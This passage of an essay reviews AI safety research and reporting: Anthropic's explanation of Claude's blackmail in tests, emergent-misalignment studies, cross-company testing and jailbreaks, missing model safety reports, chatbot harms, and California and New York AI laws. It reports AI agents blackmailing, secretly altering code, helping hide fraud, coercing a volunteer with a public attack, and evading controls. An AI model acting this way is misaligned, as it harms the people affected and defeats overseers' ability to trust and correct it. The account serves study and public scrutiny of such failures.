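*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a May 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, explains why they think the blackmail happened. They considered whether Anthropic's training had rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, and hardly any covered an agent working with tools such as email. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, where an AI that finds out about its own shutdown is usually a character in science fiction, and so treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story.

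This explanation fits the results of a related test about sabotaging research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The 16-model study had called the AI Alex.

The test's melodrama does seem to have been part of the cause, which partly supports people who thought the test contrived. But a model that plays a villain while connected to a real email account still sends real emails. The Next Web (2026) made a similar point, writing that for the victim "the cost is the same."

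The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate dropped to about 3%. The best training data was very different from the tests and showed an AI giving careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. It worked as well as the largest set of scenarios resembling the tests, with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

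According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. The earliest of those scores deserve less credit because, as Kutasov and colleagues disclose, Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test. They also report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The stories used in the fix were not about blackmail, they write, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, though The Next Web gave the impression that the stories were about AI characters in situations like the one in the test.

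Opus 4.5's zero is better evidence, but the training data for that model and every later one may well have included text about Kyle Johnson. For their experiments, the researchers picked models whose main training ended before the 16-model study came out, to be certain that the training data did not cover it. Kutasov and colleagues do not treat the zero as a guarantee, and say their methods can't rule out other situations in which Claude would do serious harm on its own.

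Some of the original researchers looked for such situations by running simulations with newer models from six companies. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents secretly altered code, helped a user hide fraud, mislabelled data or coached people to disclose confidential information. Because the researchers were deliberately searching for failures, the results provide little evidence of how common these are. The paper also mentions an incident that happened outside any test and had no equivalent in June 2025. After a volunteer on a software project rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This was an attempt at coercion, though not blackmail.

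### Emergent misalignment

According to a news aggregator, Zeff also covered June 2025 research by OpenAI on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on wrong or harmful answers in one narrow area starts to behave badly more broadly. Other researchers had discovered the effect by training a model to write insecure code. OpenAI wanted to know what changes inside a model when this happens.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked it for quick ways to make money. The retrained model suggested robbing a bank, while the original model suggested freelancing and selling valuables.

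*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the full paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), describes how they looked for the cause. As a language model works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which nobody can read directly. The researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break these down into about 2.1 million "features", each of which tends to become active for a particular kind of content. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had increased the most after the bad training, then artificially turned up each one and found ten that strongly affected the model's behaviour.

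The most notable of the ten was one the researchers called a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal or the villain of a story. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down made the badly trained models behave better. Changing the feature changed the behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, turning it down almost eliminated the bad behaviour in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice, and turning it up far enough to produce malicious answers sometimes made the answers incoherent.

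OpenAI's explanation resembles the one Anthropic reached a year later for the blackmail. Models learn many characters from text, including bad ones, and training can lead a model to act like the wrong one.

The effect was also less dramatic in more realistic conditions. Most of the bad advice came from an AI that the researchers had asked for wrong answers. When people had written the text, broad misalignment appeared only if the model was already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive, but not broadly malicious.

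OpenAI described models misaligned by training on bad examples as easy to "re-align". It took the model it had trained on insecure code, trained it further on just 120 examples of secure code, and then measured 0% misalignment. It reported that even data unrelated to the original bad examples could re-align a model.

That claim has held up less well than the rest. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also trained models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests. But when the researchers asked for an answer formatted as Python code, which resembled the original training, the models gave malicious answers again.

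They found the same pattern when they mixed good and bad examples from the start. When insecure code made up a fifth of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test and 22% of the time when the prompt looked like a coding task. In another experiment, the bad examples were poisonous fish recipes, and the resulting model was harmless unless the prompt mentioned fishing or the sea.

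The new results count mainly against OpenAI's broader claim that unrelated data also works, and they don't refute its main experiment. That experiment used 120 examples of secure code, which may have repaired the model's behaviour in the same setting where the trouble began, whereas Dubiński and colleagues retrained their models on general conversation. The results also make any score of 0% less reassuring, because a developer who doesn't know what the bad examples looked like won't know which cue to test for.

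### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

A company that tests its own model chooses the tests and decides what to publish. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to reduce this problem by running safety tests on each other's models. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study*, cites a TechCrunch interview in which Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, spoke about the growing importance of such collaborations.

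Zaremba was describing his own company's project, but the case for it doesn't depend on trusting him, because a rival has an incentive to look hard for flaws. A rival may also exaggerate them, although that is risky when the other company has access to its model too. The arrangement still depended on goodwill, and a tester that can lose access at any time is not fully independent. Gülen notes that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access over alleged misuse.

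ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* gives as a main finding that reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, resisted "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. GPT-4.1, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, was more vulnerable. The resistance was relative, since Anthropic had written in its own system card that Claude Opus 4 was "susceptible to jailbreaks with effort". The two findings can both be true because the joint tests lasted a few weeks and a determined attacker has longer.

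OpenAI published its results after releasing GPT-5, and said the new model had substantially improved on problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Anthropic later did something similar with the blackmail test, explaining the failure in detail after its newer models passed. It's good that companies publish these results, but the timing means readers learn most about a flaw when the company can say it has been fixed.

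Improvements in one model don't necessarily carry over to the next, either, as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra showed a year later.

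## Reporting on missing safety reports, Grok, chatbot harm and state laws

Readers could check the stories about Claude's blackmail against Anthropic's system card. In the spring of 2025, Google and OpenAI each released a model without such a document, so reporters had to write about the missing documents and why the companies hadn't published them.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet. TechCrunch reported that the model came out without a safety report, though whether Zeff wrote the story is unconfirmed. Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, complained the same week that Google's announcement did not mention safety.

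Google had promised governments more than this. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on significant new models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists similar promises in a G7 code of conduct from October 2023 and in commitments from a Seoul summit in May 2024.

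A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google also treated the model as unfinished. Gülen (2025) writes in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage.

The White House pledge, as Transformer quotes it, covers public releases and sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it was late but had not broken the pledge. The "experimental" label is a weaker defence because the public could already use the model and Google was making it widely available to American college students.

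Three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page model card. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, calling the card "meager". The card lacked key results, such as whether testers could trick the model into giving instructions for bioweapons. Bankston suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release and still hadn't, but he said it might instead have finished them and be withholding the results until the full launch. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

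A longer version of the card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, makes Bankston's suspicion more plausible. According to the card, Google sets alert thresholds well below its "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. If a model stays under an alert threshold, Google assumes that the models it builds before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level. By this reasoning, tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had already made Google confident about Gemini 2.5. The company could therefore have released the new model before finishing these tests on it without breaking its own procedure. Its statement to Fortune had mentioned "development" and "assurance" evaluations, and the card lists the tests for critical capabilities separately from both.

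In the tests, the March version reached no critical level, but it crossed the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. On one set of hacking challenges, it solved 6 of 8 easy problems, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google said it would test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Google had promised to report this sort of finding, but people had been using the model for at least three weeks before they could read about the warning.

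Google followed with a full technical report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Gemini 2.5. In April, Google's spokesperson had not answered whether the institute had tested the model. Google still didn't say when the testing took place, and the lawmakers wanted it to publish exact testing dates for each release.

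On 15 April 2025, Zeff posted that OpenAI would not release a system card for GPT-4.1, although it had done so for most earlier models. OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", which Zeff called an "excuse". OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

"Excuse" is a little harsh if the standard is the White House pledge, which covers only models ahead of the industry frontier. Under the pledge, OpenAI had a better case for publishing nothing than Google had for publishing late. But OpenAI's reason was poor as a judgement about risk. Kahn and Nolan note that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the level that would have blocked its release. Without a new report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that level. Two months later, GPT-4.1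 misbehaved far more often than GPT-4o in Anthropic's 16-model study.

### Grok 4

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic abuse. Around the same time, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card. Zeff reported for TechCrunch on how safety researchers at rival companies reacted. Al-Sibai retold the story for Futurism in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, crediting TechCrunch.

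Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He said that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". He acknowledged that OpenAI and Google had problems of their own, but said that, unlike xAI, they at least did something to assess safety before release and wrote down what they found.

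Both men worked for companies that compete with xAI. Barak acknowledged this, writing that he had not wanted to post about Grok for that reason but that "it's not about competition". He would presumably have said this even if competition had motivated him. Better support for his claim is that he gave other competitors, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, credit for publishing system cards.

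The rivalry matters less for criticisms that outsiders could check. Anyone could see that xAI had published no system card, and anyone with an account could ask Grok about chemical weapons. An anonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong tested Grok 4 and concluded that it had "no meaningful safety guardrails". But Marks had no obvious way of knowing what xAI had done in private, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities.

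Hendrycks also had an interest, and Al-Sibai's account includes no results from him. So the claim that xAI published nothing still holds, though it is unproven that the company tested nothing. xAI could have settled the matter by publishing its tests. Marks's contrast was also too generous to OpenAI, which three months earlier had declined to document its testing of GPT-4.1.

### Chatbots and vulnerable users

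Barak also criticised Grok's "companion mode", which he said took the worst existing problems with emotional dependence and tried to amplify them. Zeff reported on similar problems at larger companies that year. In August 2025 he wrote that Meta was changing how it trained its chatbots to stop them having inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers, after another report found that Meta had been allowing "sensual" ones. Meta called the changes "interim". Meta's decision to change the training is good evidence that the problem was real, but an announcement can't show that the new training works.

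In October Zeff covered a case of what he called "delusional spiraling", in which a person's false beliefs grow over a long exchange with a chatbot. The New York Times had first reported the case, which involved Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT in May 2025. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published his own analysis of the case. He told Zeff, "I'm really concerned by how OpenAI handled support here."

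User support is a separate problem from sycophancy. OpenAI said GPT-5 was less sycophantic, which would make it less likely to encourage a delusion, but that wouldn't help a user who already believes one and needs support from the company. A system card wouldn't reveal failures of support, since it covers tests of the model and not how the company treats users afterwards.

Adler had worked at OpenAI, but he analyzed a single case, which can't show how often such failures happen, and this one was already famous because it was extreme. In another sign of trouble, Zeff reported within two months of Adler's analysis that Andrea Vallone, whose team worked on ChatGPT's responses to users in crisis, was leaving OpenAI.

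In April 2025, a month before the Brooks case, OpenAI also stopped assessing models for persuasion risks before release. According to Kahn and Nolan, that category included a model's ability to convince people of misinformation. It's unclear whether such tests would have detected a chatbot that agrees with a user's own mistake instead of introducing a new one.

### California's two bills

Bankston said in April 2025 that if companies kept failing to meet their voluntary commitments, lawmakers would have to write transparency rules the companies could not avoid. California's legislature had already passed a stronger bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September that year.

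*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's second bill, also describes his first, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers of the largest models to put safeguards in place before training, including a way to shut the whole system down. Developers would have had to assess each model before release and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance, and a new state board would have overseen the rules. Owners of large computing clusters would also have had to assess whether customers meant to train one of these large models.

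Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, argued that catastrophic threats from AI might appear quickly. In a press release from the California State Senate, he called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble". Opponents feared that the bill would hold back innovation. Goldman (2024) reports in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Wiener compared the two camps to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*.

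In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI and might have to act without Congress. He objected to the bill because it covered models based on their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security while applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

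Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which picks out models by the same measure of computing power. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as good for business. Since Newsom accepted a size threshold the second time, it can't have been a decisive objection on its own. What had changed most was how much the law demanded of companies. New York has since adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act:

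| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | All developers of covered models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty at release | Assess the model, and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a summary of the risk assessment | Publish a summary of the risk assessment |
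| Independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report summarising their risk assessments and the results. A system card can serve as this report. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the relevant authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

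Had these rules applied in the spring of 2025, Google could not have published its risk assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the release, provided the model passed the computing threshold. OpenAI also could not have exempted GPT-4.1 by pointing to better models, because the definition does not depend on benchmark rankings. But companies often keep secret how much computing power they use, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether a model is exempt.

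The law would have done less about Grok 4. The committee notes that SB 53 sets no standard for assessing risk and only requires developers to explain whether and how they do it. A company could run weak tests, describe them accurately and comply. Smaller developers need only publish basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. Still, the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A claim like Hendrycks's could have legal consequences today if xAI itself made it.

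These rules don't cover what happened to Brooks. They define a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A chatbot that feeds one person's delusions or posts antisemitic abuse doesn't meet this definition.

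SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, though few of the people who talk to Zeff would benefit. It covers employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover disclosures to reporters or to outside evaluators such as METR. The OpenAI economists who objected to the handling of their research would not have qualified for protection.

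### The arguments over SB 53

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, which Zeff covered for TechCrunch. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* describes it as the first large AI company to do so. Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. In its letter to the legislature, it argued that without legal duties, competition would give companies a growing incentive to cut back on safety work and disclosure. The late Gemini report and the missing GPT-4.1 report fit that prediction, although neither proves that competition was the cause.

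Anthropic had its own reasons to support the bill. It said the bill would formalise things the company already did, so the law would require it to change little while forcing less open rivals to catch up. Anthropic also endorsed the bill three days after amendments removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Its support is therefore good evidence that the final version was lenient enough for a leading developer to accept, but weaker evidence that the bill would make AI much safer.

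Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed the bill unless the legislature changed it further. They cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful and risky model, and argued that a revenue threshold misses such companies. They warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal the confidential risk summaries that developers would have to send the state every three months. They also called a $1 million penalty excessive for a paperwork mistake and asked for at least 60 days to correct errors.

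Their point about small companies is strong. The experts Newsom asked to study the issue after his veto also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. SB 53 addresses this only in part, by making smaller developers of frontier models report incidents and by asking a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027. The complaint about penalties is less convincing. Penalties depend on how serious the violation is and are capped at $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual sales for a company with revenue of $500 million. A company that wanted to hide an embarrassing result could easily afford that, so the bad publicity of a lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent.

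### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version than the sponsors had wanted on 19 December, after pressure from the technology industry. Hochul objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, she had agreed on changes with the legislature and signed them on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

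New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches much of the text of California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Neither state's definition of an incident is broad. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, caused no reported deaths or injuries, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

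New York will also have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with the office, name their major owners and help fund it. The office can write new rules and may consider requiring further disclosures, so the law could become stricter without another vote. But the amended text no longer includes the original bill's protections for whistleblowers, which also covered contractors.

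The law also leaves some room for the argument Google made about Gemini. A developer must provide a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, but New York's definition excludes sharing a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it. A company could claim that an "experimental" release falls under this exclusion, though that would be hard to defend if it was also offering the model to college students across the country.
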